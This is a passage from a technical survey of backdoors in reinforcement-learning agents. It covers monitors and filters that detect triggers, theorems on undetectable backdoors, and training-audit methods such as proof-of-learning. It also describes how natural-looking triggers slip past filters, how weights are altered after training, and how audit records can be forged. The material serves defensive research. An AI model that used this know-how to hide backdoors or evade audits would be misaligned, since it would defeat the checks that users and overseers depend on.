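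$$\hat{s} = UU^{\top}s.$$

The filter keeps the part of the observation that varies in normal play and removes the rest. For example, in a two-pixel image whose second pixel is always black, every clean observation has the form $(x, 0)$. If a trigger turns the second pixel white, the observation might be $(0.6, 1)$, and the filter changes it back to $(0.6, 0)$. But if the trigger is an unusual value of the first pixel, such as $0.95$, the filter leaves the observation $(0.95, 0)$ unchanged.

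Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis demonstrated the same weakness in Breakout. The filter removed a white square in the corner of the screen, but it did not remove a natural-looking trigger, a missing tile in the wall of bricks, and the backdoor still worked. Missing tiles are common in Breakout, although the rules of the game make the exact pattern used as the trigger practically impossible. Changing the number of samples or directions made little difference.

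The filter also took several days to run, longer than the agent took to train, so a user with that much computing time could have trained a new agent instead.

The filter can damage normal play even when it removes the trigger. In the BIRD experiments, filtering raised the average return of backdoored Breakout agents from 8 to 140 when the trigger was present, but lowered their normal return from 298 to 142. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis found settings at which a Breakout agent kept its normal performance, so the damage probably depends on the filter's settings.

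### Monitoring the network while it runs

A natural-looking trigger may be hard to see in the image but easier to detect inside the network, because the backdoored agent has to respond to it. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis tested this idea in a grid environment similar to LavaWorld, again using a cross of lava squares as the trigger. They trained one clean and one backdoored agent, and both succeeded in about 95% of ordinary episodes.

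They first compared the activations of the backdoored agent's 256 policy neurons, that is, how strongly each one responded, when the trigger was in view and when the goal was in view. Many neurons responded differently. They then built a simple monitor that needs no examples of the trigger:

1. Run the agent for 10,000 clean episodes and record the activations of 64 neurons.
2. Set limits for each neuron so that 2% of its normal values are below the lower limit and 2% are above the upper one.
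3. During use, count how many activations fall outside these limits.
4. Raise an alarm if the count exceeds a chosen threshold.

The threshold is necessary because each neuron is outside its limits about 4% of the time in normal play, so on average two or three of the 64 neurons are outside their limits at any moment.

The best version detected 92% of the episodes that contained a trigger and gave a false alarm in 3% of the clean ones. This is a strong result for a method that takes so little compute, but it comes from one backdoored agent in one environment, and it is the best of nine versions. A user can choose the threshold by measuring false alarms in clean episodes, but without the trigger they can't measure how many attacks they would miss.

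The monitor also works only when the trigger appears, so it cannot certify an agent before use. Its alarm is useful if something safe can happen next, such as a human driver taking over. The published rates are for whole episodes and do not show how often the alarm comes before the agent does any harm. The experiment did not test an attacker who trains the backdoor to keep the neurons within their normal limits.

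### What each method requires from the user

| Method | What the user needs | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Clean and backdoored agents for the same task, often hundreds | A probability |
| BIRD | The policy and value networks, a clean environment, and enough computing power for further training | A possible trigger and a repaired agent |
| Bharti and colleagues' filter | Thousands of clean observations and, in one test, days of computing | Filtered observations |
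| Activation monitor | The policy network and thousands of clean episodes | An alarm while the agent is running |

Users can easily overlook the clean environment in this list, because most already have a simulator and assume it is safe. A malicious simulator, as in the Daze attack, can show the trigger while the user collects supposedly clean data. The filter may then learn the trigger as part of normal variation, and the monitor may set its limits too wide. BIRD compares returns, so it also depends on rewards that haven't been tampered with. Users can partly protect themselves by installing the simulator from a different source than the agent and calculating the rewards in their own code.

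For a typical user, the activation monitor is the most practical of these methods. It needs no backdoored examples, no retraining and little computing power beyond running the agent. Weight analysis makes more sense for a model repository or a large company, which could train one collection of known agents and use it to check many uploads for the same task.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 public agents has a backdoor, and that a detector finds 92% of them and wrongly flags 3% of clean agents. The 92% and 3% are the activation monitor's rates for episodes, applied here to whole agents.

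Among 100,000 agents, 100 would have a backdoor and the detector would flag 92 of them. It would also flag 2,997 of the 99,900 clean agents. The chance that a flagged agent really has a backdoor is therefore

$$\frac{92}{92 + 2997} \approx 3\%.$$

The monitor's published F1 score of 0.94 is consistent with these detection and false-alarm rates only if about half of the test episodes contain a trigger, far more than would in real use.

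For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.09%. To be 95% confident that a detector's rate is below 0.09%, the researchers would need to test it on more than 3,000 clean agents without a single false alarm. The Colorful Memory round had 48 agents. If half were clean and a detector flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 12%.

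A second test would help if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, about 85 backdoored and 90 clean agents would fail both tests, so nearly half of the agents that failed both would have a backdoor. In practice the mistakes may well overlap, because both tests can flag an unusual but clean agent.

The alarm has raised the estimated risk thirtyfold, from 0.1% to 3%, but whether that is worth acting on depends on what the user would lose by replacing the agent. Someone who wants an agent for a video game can download another one. A company that has built a robot around the agent would lose much more, and would probably want to find the trigger first.

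If the detector raises no alarm, the estimated risk falls from 0.1% to about 0.008%. This estimate is low mostly because of the assumption that backdoors are rare, but it also depends on the 92% detection rate. Some backdoors provably cannot be found, and if the detector is public, even an ordinary attacker can run it on their own altered agents and upload only one that passes.

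## Theory: what testing and inspection can prove

Someone who tests an agent and sees nothing wrong has learned something, and for ordinary faults it is easy to calculate how much. Suppose a fault appears with probability $p$ in each episode, independently of the other episodes. The chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ episodes is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

Vyas and colleagues used 150 episodes to evaluate their attacks. A test of that length has about a 78% chance of showing a fault that occurs with 1% probability per episode.

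If the fault never appears in $n$ episodes, the same formula gives an upper limit on its rate. A fault with rate $p$ per episode has a 5% chance of not appearing when $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$ unless $n$ is small. The user can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about $3/n$.

| Episodes without a fault | Upper limit on the fault rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
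| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The five-episode check in Stable-Baselines3's example code is in the first row. At 20 seconds per episode, running the number of episodes in the last row would take about a week.

### When an attacker chooses the moment

The calculation assumes that the test episodes are a random sample of the episodes in later use. This assumption fails with a backdoor, because the trigger may never occur by chance during testing, and the attacker can show it in any later episode they choose. After 150 clean episodes, the user knows that the trigger probably appears in fewer than 2% of ordinary episodes, but not what the agent will do when someone deliberately puts the trigger in front of its camera. More clean episodes do not help, because $p$ describes only how often the test environment produces the trigger.

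*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of customers. But the company could still secretly sell applicants instructions for changing the last digits of the requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan.

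A single triggered step can remove most of an agent's return. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the observation filter described earlier, gives a small example. The agent normally moves left, which earns nothing at first but leads to a discounted return of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 99 if $\gamma = 0.99$. If the attacker shows the trigger once, at the first step, the agent moves right, immediately earns a reward of 1, and can never get back to the larger rewards. Its return falls from 99 to 1, even though the triggered step itself earns more than the normal move would.

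A user could also search for triggers. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) does this for agents with an opponent, looking for sequences of the opponent's moves that lower the agent's return while using as few simulated steps as possible. The Atari game Boxing has 18 actions, so there are $18^4 = 104{,}976$ sequences of four moves, but about 3.6 trillion of ten. A good search need not try them all if part of the trigger already makes the agent play slightly worse. If the agent responds only to the complete sequence, the search has no drop in return to follow until it tries that sequence.

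### A bound on lost performance

Vyas and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why InfrectroRL, their attack on finished weights, can leave normal performance almost intact. The attack turns a few neurons into a pathway that carries the trigger's signal to the output, so those neurons no longer do their original job. On clean observations the pathway is inactive, and the altered policy has the same expected return as the original policy with that pathway removed, or "pruned". Their Theorem 2 limits how much the pruning can cost:

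$$\big|J(\pi) - J(\pi_p)\big| \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\delta}_{\text{transition term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{2\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{B_j}{\sigma_f}}_{\text{policy term}}.$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi$ is the original policy, $\pi_p$ is the pruned one, and $J$ is the expected discounted return.
- $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.
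- $\delta$ is an upper limit on how much the two policies' next-state probabilities differ, on average, in one step. It ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).
- $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the random noise in the policy's actions, which follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution around the network's output.
- $B_j$ measures how strongly input $j$, the one the pruning disconnects, can affect the output.

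For a network with $H$ hidden neurons,

$$B_j = L_\phi \sum_{i=1}^{H} |W_{2,i}\,W_{1,ij}|,$$

where $W_{1,ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to hidden neuron $i$, $W_{2,i}$ is the weight from that neuron to the output, and $L_\phi$ is the steepest slope of the neurons' activation function (1 for the most common types).

Take $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, so that the largest possible return is 100. The policy term is then $200B_j/\sigma_f$. If $\delta = 0.001$, the transition term adds

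$$2 \times \frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.01^2} = 19.8.$$

A difference of a tenth of a percentage point per step therefore allows a loss of almost a fifth of the maximum return.

Suppose the network has 64 hidden neurons, $\sigma_f = 1$, and all the weights in the sum are 0.01. Then $B_j = 0.0064$, and the policy term is 1.28 points. If the weights are 0.1 instead, the policy term is 128 points, which is useless as a limit because no policy can lose more than 100.

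The user also needs a value for $\delta$. Both policies act in the same environment, so their next states can differ only because their actions differ, and $B_j/\sigma_f$ is a safe estimate of $\delta$. With this estimate, the whole bound simplifies to

$$\frac{2r_{\max}B_j}{\sigma_f(1-\gamma)^2} = 20{,}000\,\frac{B_j}{\sigma_f}.$$

Even the network with the small weights then has a bound of 128 points. Its real loss may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

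The theorem covers policies with one hidden layer and Gaussian actions, but the experiments used Atari agents, which process images and choose from a fixed list of actions. Vyas and colleagues consider it straightforward to extend the theorem to more fully connected layers, but they leave convolutional layers, the usual kind for images, to future research. The proof also disconnects a single input, while the attack takes over a neuron in each layer. So the theorem is at best a rough explanation of the Atari results, in which the Qbert agent lost about 15% of its normal score.

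A very small loss in performance is hard to measure. If the loss is 1 point and returns have a standard deviation of 10, a user needs about 1,600 episodes with each policy for an 80% chance of detecting it. But an upper bound on the loss does not prove that no detector works, because a detector doesn't have to use returns. In a fully connected network, InfrectroRL sets to zero every weight between its first neuron and the inputs outside the trigger, so someone who inspects the weights might notice a neuron that has zero weights for almost the whole image.

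### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove something much stronger about certain classifiers. They compare an honest training program with a malicious one, which returns a model together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change any input so that the model's answer changes. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the two programs' models noticeably better than by guessing. If $h$ is an honest model, $\tilde{h}$ is a backdoored one, and a test $D$ outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, this means that

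$$\big|\Pr[D(h)=1] - \Pr[D(\tilde{h})=1]\big|$$

is negligibly small for every test $D$ whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

The results depend on whether the inspector can see the weights:

| | Without the weights (black-box) | With the weights (white-box) |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector can do | Choose inputs and see the outputs | Read the architecture, weights and training data |
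| Models covered | Any classifier | Two types of network with one hidden layer of random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard (first type), or the planted clique problem is (second type) |
| Main limitation | The weights may reveal the backdoor | Ordinary deep networks are not covered |

Digital signatures depend on one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids. The planted clique problem is to find a hidden group of points, all connected to one another, in a large random network. Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard, and a fast enough algorithm for one of them would remove any guarantee that rests on it.

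Someone who has the weights may notice that a network with the black-box backdoor contains something unusual, but without the key they cannot feasibly find a single input on which it behaves differently from the original. Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network, adding one layer and keeping its size similar, so that gradient descent (the standard training method) does not change it at all. However, a user who checked would see that the weights never change, which would be suspicious.

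In the white-box case, the hidden layer consists of fixed random numbers, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof that training followed the published procedure would therefore not rule out the backdoor unless it also covered the source of randomness.

However, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that in the lattice-based version of this white-box result, someone without the key can efficiently find even more effective changes to the input, so the key gives the attacker no special power. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) turns this version into a working program, but does not implement the reduction to the lattice problem, which is the basis for the claim that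 nobody can detect the backdoor.

### Deeper and pretrained networks

Later research has extended the white-box results to networks closer to those in use, though each extension has conditions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers much more general networks, but only if the honest models are also obfuscated, meaning deliberately scrambled so that nobody can read how they work. Bogdanov and colleagues say the form of obfuscation this requires is still far from practical.

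Bogdanov and colleagues' own result applies to deep networks and holds even if the inspector has unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ numbers, the honest and backdoored models differ statistically by about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs and $m = 100$ this is 0.1, so an inspector shown equal numbers of honest and backdoored models would classify at most 55% of them correctly on average. The result requires a random, frozen first layer, later layers that neither enlarge nor shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs. Pixel values are whole numbers, but agents like the racing agent normally train their first layer too. The backdoor is also unusual in that it makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output.

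*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the situation of someone downloading a model. It adds a backdoor to a trained image classifier by altering the last layers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 over guessing, which corresponds to being right about 56% of the time when half the models have a backdoor.

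The proof compares the backdoored classifier with a copy of the clean one to which the researchers added random noise. Under certain conditions, this noisy copy gives the same answers as the original, so a detector that flagged it would be raising a false alarm. This is reasonable for deciding whether a model has a backdoor, but a user might be happy to reject any altered model, and comparing the weights with a trusted copy of the original would reveal both the noise and the backdoor. The guarantee is for very wide networks. At the sizes tested, the attack reduced normal accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which could expose the backdoor to someone who knows the original's accuracy.

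### From classifiers to agents

All these theorems are about classifiers, which make a single prediction, whereas a policy acts many times and influences its later inputs. Part of the theory still applies to policies. A simulator is an efficient program, so if running a network as a policy for a million steps could expose its backdoor, the simulator and the network together would form an efficient test for it. By definition, no efficient test can expose an undetectable backdoor. Testing such a network in an environment therefore does not reveal the backdoor, as long as the environment does not contain the attacker's key.

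But nobody appears to have proved that an attacker can plant such a backdoor in the kind of policy people usually download, a deep image network with every layer trained. In addition, the applicant in the bank example controls the exact digits of the input, but someone who holds a sign in front of a robot's camera cannot control the exact value of every pixel.

In other ways, an agent gives attackers more options than a classifier does. In *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025), the trigger changes how the environment responds to the agent's actions. The definitions for classifiers do not cover this, because a classifier has no environment.

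### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People wash their hands without first checking for germs, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, apply the same idea to backdoors. A simple version is randomised smoothing, in which the user adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most common answer. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes, give the guarantee for models with two possible answers. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the most common answer has probability $p_y$, no change to the input smaller than

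$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_y)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With noise of 10 grey levels per pixel and $p_y = 0.9$, $R$ is about 12.8. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of 255, so the guarantee does not cover even a one-pixel trigger. Covering it would take noise of about 199 grey levels, which would drown the image. An attacker can also corrupt the model's answers in the whole area around a chosen input, in which case most of the noisy copies give the wrong answer too.

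Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this by querying the model at inputs far from the suspicious one. Suppose a calculator gives wrong answers for 15% of sums, scattered at random. To calculate $x + y$, the user can choose a random number $r$, work out $x + r$ and $y - r$ by hand, and add the two results on the calculator. If the user does this 11 times with different values of $r$, the majority answer is wrong less than 0.3% of the time. For models, they prove similar guarantees even against malicious errors, provided that the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of certain simple logical functions such as shallow decision trees. The user doesn't need the weights. But there is no obvious reason why the best action in Breakout should be such a simple function of the pixels, so the method is not yet a practical defence for agents.

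The observation filter by Bharti and colleagues does have a guarantee for policies that act in sequence, and it holds even if the attacker chooses when to show the trigger based on everything that has happened so far. The policy must respond smoothly to changes in its input, and the trigger must lie entirely in directions that the filter removes, which the missing tile in Breakout did not. The number of clean observations needed grows in proportion to

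$$\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2},$$

where $D$ is the number of inputs and $\varepsilon$ is the loss in return that the user accepts because the filter has only a limited sample. For a Boxing agent with 32 inputs, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this is 3.2 billion, before several other factors. Even with unlimited observations, some loss can remain if normal observations also vary in the directions that the filter removes. The filter worked in some experiments with far fewer observations, so the formula is probably very cautious, but a user with a realistic sample gets no meaningful guarantee from it.

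### Limits on the attacker

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) shows when defence is possible in a game where the defender must decide whether a given input is the trigger. The attacker chooses a function, receives a randomly drawn trigger, and changes the function's answer for that trigger. The attacker may change the function's answers on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.

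A defender with unlimited computing power nearly always wins if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the allowed functions can produce every possible combination of answers. A network the size of the racing agent's, with about 860,000 weights, may well have a VC dimension of at least that order, so the altered inputs would have to be much rarer than one in a million. In this game, a rarer trigger is easier to defend against, although it is harder to find by testing. Christiano and colleagues show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, a defender with realistic computing power can still fail when the functions are general programs. The trigger must also be chosen at random, because the game becomes too easy for attackers if they choose their own, as they normally would.

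Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if an attacker successfully plants a backdoor only through the labels of training examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule for recognising the trigger. The attack works only if the training process learns this rule from the examples, and the defender can run the same process. In experiments with four language models, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

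This is of limited help to someone with a downloaded agent, because they would first need examples of the trigger. Kaneko's proof also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. The result does not apply to InfrectroRL or Choudhary and colleagues' attack, which change the weights directly.

### Undetectable and undetected

Theorems show that some backdoors in particular types of model cannot be detected, under assumptions that most cryptographers consider reasonable. Proving this requires constructing only one backdoor that defeats every efficient test, so it does not establish that typical backdoors go undetected. That depends on what attackers and users actually do, which only experiments and surveys can settle. The detectors' high scores in the TrojAI contests do not contradict the theorems, because the test team planted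 those backdoors by ordinary training and made no attempt to hide them cryptographically.

Scanning is still useful, because most attackers would probably use a simple published method, which a detector may catch. But no scanner can prove that an arbitrary file is free of backdoors, however well it scored on known examples. A scan that finds nothing rules out only the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can recognise. Finding a trigger that reliably makes an agent crash is more conclusive, because anyone can repeat the test and confirm that the agent is unsafe.

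## Re-running and auditing the training

A user who cannot prove that a policy is clean by examining it can instead check how its publisher trained it. If the published code and settings reproduce the published weights exactly, nobody altered those weights after training, which rules out an attack like InfrectroRL. This check requires repeating at least part of the training.

### Reproducible builds

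Software developers already do something similar with reproducible builds. A developer publishes source code together with the compiled program. Other people independently compile the same source with the same tools and compare the hashes of their results with that of the published program. If all the hashes match, an attacker could have hidden something in the program only by putting it in the source, where others can read it, or by compromising everyone's tools in the same way.

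A matching hash is strong evidence, but a different hash shows only that something differed. The builders must also agree on the source. Under certain packaging conditions, a build from the xz release archive contained the backdoor, while a build from the public repository would not have. Two people comparing these builds would have seen different hashes but would still have had to find the cause.

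Training is much harder to repeat exactly than compilation. Compilation usually follows the same steps every time, and developers can remove most of the remaining variation, such as timestamps.

### Why a second run gives different weights

Computers round most of the numbers in a neural network after every operation, so the order of additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.00 + 0.004 to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 still gives 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A GPU splits long sums into many parallel parts and may combine them in a different order each time.

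A single operation that can add numbers in a different order on each run is enough to give every run's weights a different hash. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes an experiment in which the same small network was trained 1,000 times with one such operation. After only ten passes over the data, all 1,000 models had different weights.

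That experiment used a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning a rounding difference can also change the data. Suppose an agent moves left if a random number between 0 and 1 is below the probability its network calculates. One machine calculates 0.5000000 and another 0.5000001. With the same seed, both machines draw the same number, so they choose the same action unless that number falls between the two probabilities, which happens about once in 10 million decisions. Over 10 million training decisions, there is a 63% chance that at least one action differs, even if the rounding difference never grows.

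After that action, the two agents are in different situations, so they collect different experience, which leads to different updates and further differences in their actions. With continuous actions, such as the racing car's steering, even a tiny rounding difference can change the action slightly, and the simulator carries that change forward.

The simulator can also cause differences between training runs. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes this problem in IsaacGym, which simulates thousands of robots at once on a GPU. Even with a fixed seed, the timing of other work on the GPU can change the order of operations, so another system may not reproduce the results exactly.

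### Early studies of repeated training

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, showed how much the random seed alone can affect training results. They used TRPO, an older relative of PPO, to train ten agents to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, varying only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. A statistical test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, which would normally suggest that the two groups were trained with different methods.

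In the same study, returns also varied with the code. Three implementations of TRPO with the same network size averaged returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. A user who knows the algorithm and network size but not the exact code may therefore train a very different agent.

In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) tried to remove the variation between training runs. They trained agents to play Breakout with deep Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action. They turned on deterministic GPU operations, fixed the initial weights, and gave each remaining source of randomness its own seeded random-number generator. These sources included exploratory actions, the selection of past experience for each update, and the random delay at the start of a game.

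When the researchers controlled every source of nondeterminism, separate runs had identical weights at every check. They then let one source vary at a time, training five agents for 20 million steps in each case, and found that a single source could substantially change performance. Even the fully controlled program produced different learning curves on two different machines, so an auditor would need matching hardware as well as the code and seeds.

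Without deterministic operations, a fixed seed can do little to make training reproducible. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) tested PPO agents that manage an investment portfolio. Repeated runs with the same seed, settings and device had test returns from −83.1% to +306.7% relative to a benchmark. This range was 70% as wide as the range for 100 different seeds. The initial weights were identical bit for bit, so the variation came from the order of the GPU's calculations during training. Portfolio returns are an unusually sensitive measure, since nearly identical portfolios can have very different returns, but the trained weights would have failed a hash comparison regardless.

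### Exact training since 2025

PyTorch has a setting for deterministic operations, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that it can slow training and may not cover every operation. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026), which trained a language model with reinforcement learning, did not use the setting because training was expected to take three to five times as long with it.

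Simulators are improving. *GzDRL* (2026) presents a deterministic way to train agents in Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator. The learning curves of five PPO runs with the same seed coincided over 500,000 steps, while those of five runs with different seeds diverged widely. This is encouraging, but all the runs used the same hardware, and matching scores are weaker evidence than matching hashes.

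Reinforcement learning for language models has a related problem within a single run. One program generates text, another updates the weights, and both calculate the probability of every word. Their results should be identical but usually differ slightly because the programs divide the work among GPUs in different ways. Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) report in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* that earlier methods for making both programs add numbers in the same order can reduce training speed by up to 91%.

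The paper's system, UniMatch, makes the order of addition irrelevant. It either divides a calculation so that each GPU computes complete results, or converts partial sums to integers, which give the same total in any order. Training took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as with the unmodified programs, so exact arithmetic need not be slow. In an experiment with a 30-billion-parameter model, ordinary training eventually collapsed, and accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 34.3% to 2.2%. With UniMatch, the model kept improving for all 300 steps. UniMatch makes two programs in one training run agree, but this does not establish that an outside auditor would get the same weights.

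The closest equivalent to a reproducible build is a language model from the company Gensyn. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how its 1.6 billion weights were trained so that an auditor can replay any step on different hardware and get the same bits. The software fixes the order of every sum, the treatment of very small numbers and the order of the training data. It also calculates each random number from the seed and a position, so the result does not depend on how a machine divides the work. The company published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps.

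Donaghy and colleagues estimate that exact training took about five times as long as ordinary optimised training in this case, or about 6.7 times as long with the time for hashing every step included. At the published speeds, an auditor with a single GPU of the type used in training would need about 15 minutes to replay one step and more than two years to replay all of the roughly 85,000 steps. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many auditors each check a few steps. The library for exact arithmetic is proprietary, so the auditors also have to trust Gensyn's software.

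### What a similar return shows

Most people who retrain an agent will get different weights, so they have to compare returns instead. If the new agent scores about as well as the published one, the published code and settings can produce an agent of that quality, and the publisher's description is at least plausible.

A similar score after retraining doesn't show that the downloaded file came from the same training. In the LavaWorld experiments, clean and backdoored agents were about equally good at reaching the goal, so a clean retrained agent would have scored about the same as a backdoored original.

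Independently written code can also produce nearly the same score. In *Numbat*, Tran and Dang (2026) rebuilt the training software for a well-known type of image detector in another programming language. While doing so, they found ten differences between their training recipe and the original, none of which caused an obvious failure. Their final detector scored 0.4956 on the standard accuracy measure, and the published score was 0.502. Someone who saw only these scores could easily think both models came from the same code.

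A very different return from retraining is also hard to interpret, because returns can vary widely between runs even without tampering, as they did for the clean Pac-Man agents in the Daze experiments. A user whose agent scores half as much as the published one may have had an unlucky random seed.

However, the user now has an agent they trained themselves. If it performs well enough, they can use it and delete the downloaded one. They then no longer have to trust the publisher's weights, though they still have to trust the code, libraries and simulator.

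### Proof-of-learning

Auditors don't have to repeat a whole run if the trainer keeps a record of it. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a procedure for this:

1. During training, the trainer saves the weights every $k$ steps. The trainer also records the settings and which training examples each step used, with hashes of those examples.
2. The trainer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it.
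3. The verifier checks that the initial weights look random in the declared way. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own record.
4. The verifier loads a saved checkpoint $W_t$ and repeats the next $k$ steps with the recorded data and settings.
5. The verifier compares the result, $W'_{t+k}$, with the trainer's next checkpoint, $W_{t+k}$, and accepts the segment if

$$d(W_{t+k},\, W'_{t+k}) \le \delta,$$

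where $d$ is a measure of distance and $\delta$ is the largest error the verifier tolerates.

The check on the initial weights prevents someone from taking another person's finished model, training it a little further and claiming the original was a lucky random start. The check is sensitive enough that about seven training steps made the weights of a small image classifier fail it.

Short segments are essential because errors accumulate. Jia and colleagues measured errors on a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated one step of the small classifier's training, the error was about 0.001. When they repeated all 78,000 steps with the same initial weights and data order, the error was 0.955, so the repeated model was almost as far from the original as an independently trained one. PyTorch's deterministic operations reduced the error to 0.569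 but did not help with a larger network.

The need for a tolerance turned out to be a serious weakness, because a forger can keep false steps within the error that the verifier has to accept. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, a team that included all the original researchers, forged records with a fraction of the computation that training requires. To save time, the original verifier checked only the segments with the largest changes in weights, so a forger could influence which segments it checked. Fang and colleagues concluded that a provably secure version would require a better understanding of how neural networks learn. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to forgery as an open problem.

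### How many segments to check

A verifier can make its checks unpredictable by choosing segments at random after the trainer has fixed the record. If one of 100 segments is forged and replaying it always exposes the forgery, a verifier who replays 10 segments has a 10% chance of finding it.

In general, if $f$ of $N$ segments are forged and the verifier checks $n$ different ones, the probability of finding at least one forgery is

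$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-f}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

The fraction is the number of ways to choose only honest segments divided by the number of ways to choose any $n$ segments. For a record with 100 segments, this gives:

| Segments checked | 1 forged | 5 forged | 10 forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 67% |
| 30 | 30% | 84% | 98% |
| 50 | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Spot checks are therefore good at finding extensive forgery but can easily miss a single false segment. Someone who alters the weights by hand may need only one, with honest training before and after it, if the backdoor survives the later training. Always checking the last segment would catch an alteration made there, but not one made earlier.

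Using several auditors can improve the chance of finding a forgery. If ten auditors each independently choose 10 of a record's 100 segments to check, they have a 65% chance of finding a single forged segment. If they divide the 100 segments among themselves, they will find it. Spot checks can also deter a publisher who releases many models. If the publisher forges one segment in each of 20 records, checking 10% of each record has an 88% chance of exposing at least one forgery.

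Re-running only a sample of the training segments saves relatively little for small agents. The racing agent trained for at most about nine hours, so an auditor with a similar machine could re-run all of its training. The main difficulty would be getting the re-run segments to match the originals closely enough.

### Controlling hardware differences

If the trainer and auditor can get exactly the same numbers, the auditor doesn't have to tolerate small differences that a forger could exploit. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieved this across three types of GPU in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*.

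In this method, the trainer and the auditor both calculate with extra precision and regularly round the results. Rounding removes most small differences, but a few values fall close to a rounding boundary and can still round differently. For example, if they round to whole numbers, the trainer's GPU might calculate 2.5001 and round up to 3, while the auditor's calculates 2.4999 and rounds down to 2. The trainer therefore records the direction of rounding for values near a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

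The auditor repeats the whole run. The trainer and auditor each arrange the hashes of their checkpoints in a tree, where each higher hash summarises the two below it. If the top hashes match, the runs were identical. If they differ, the parties move down the tree, following the branch that contains the first disagreement. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten comparisons. A judge can then replay only the training segment that led to the first mismatched checkpoint to decide who is right, which would expose a false accusation by the auditor.

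Srivastava and colleagues reproduced training exactly for an image network with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. They estimate that proof-of-learning would need more than 140 times as much storage as their method to keep its error rate low. But their auditor has to repeat the full training run with extra precision, and the trainer has to cooperate by supplying the rounding record.

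### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, move most of the work to the trainer. Their system produces a certificate while the model trains, in the following steps:

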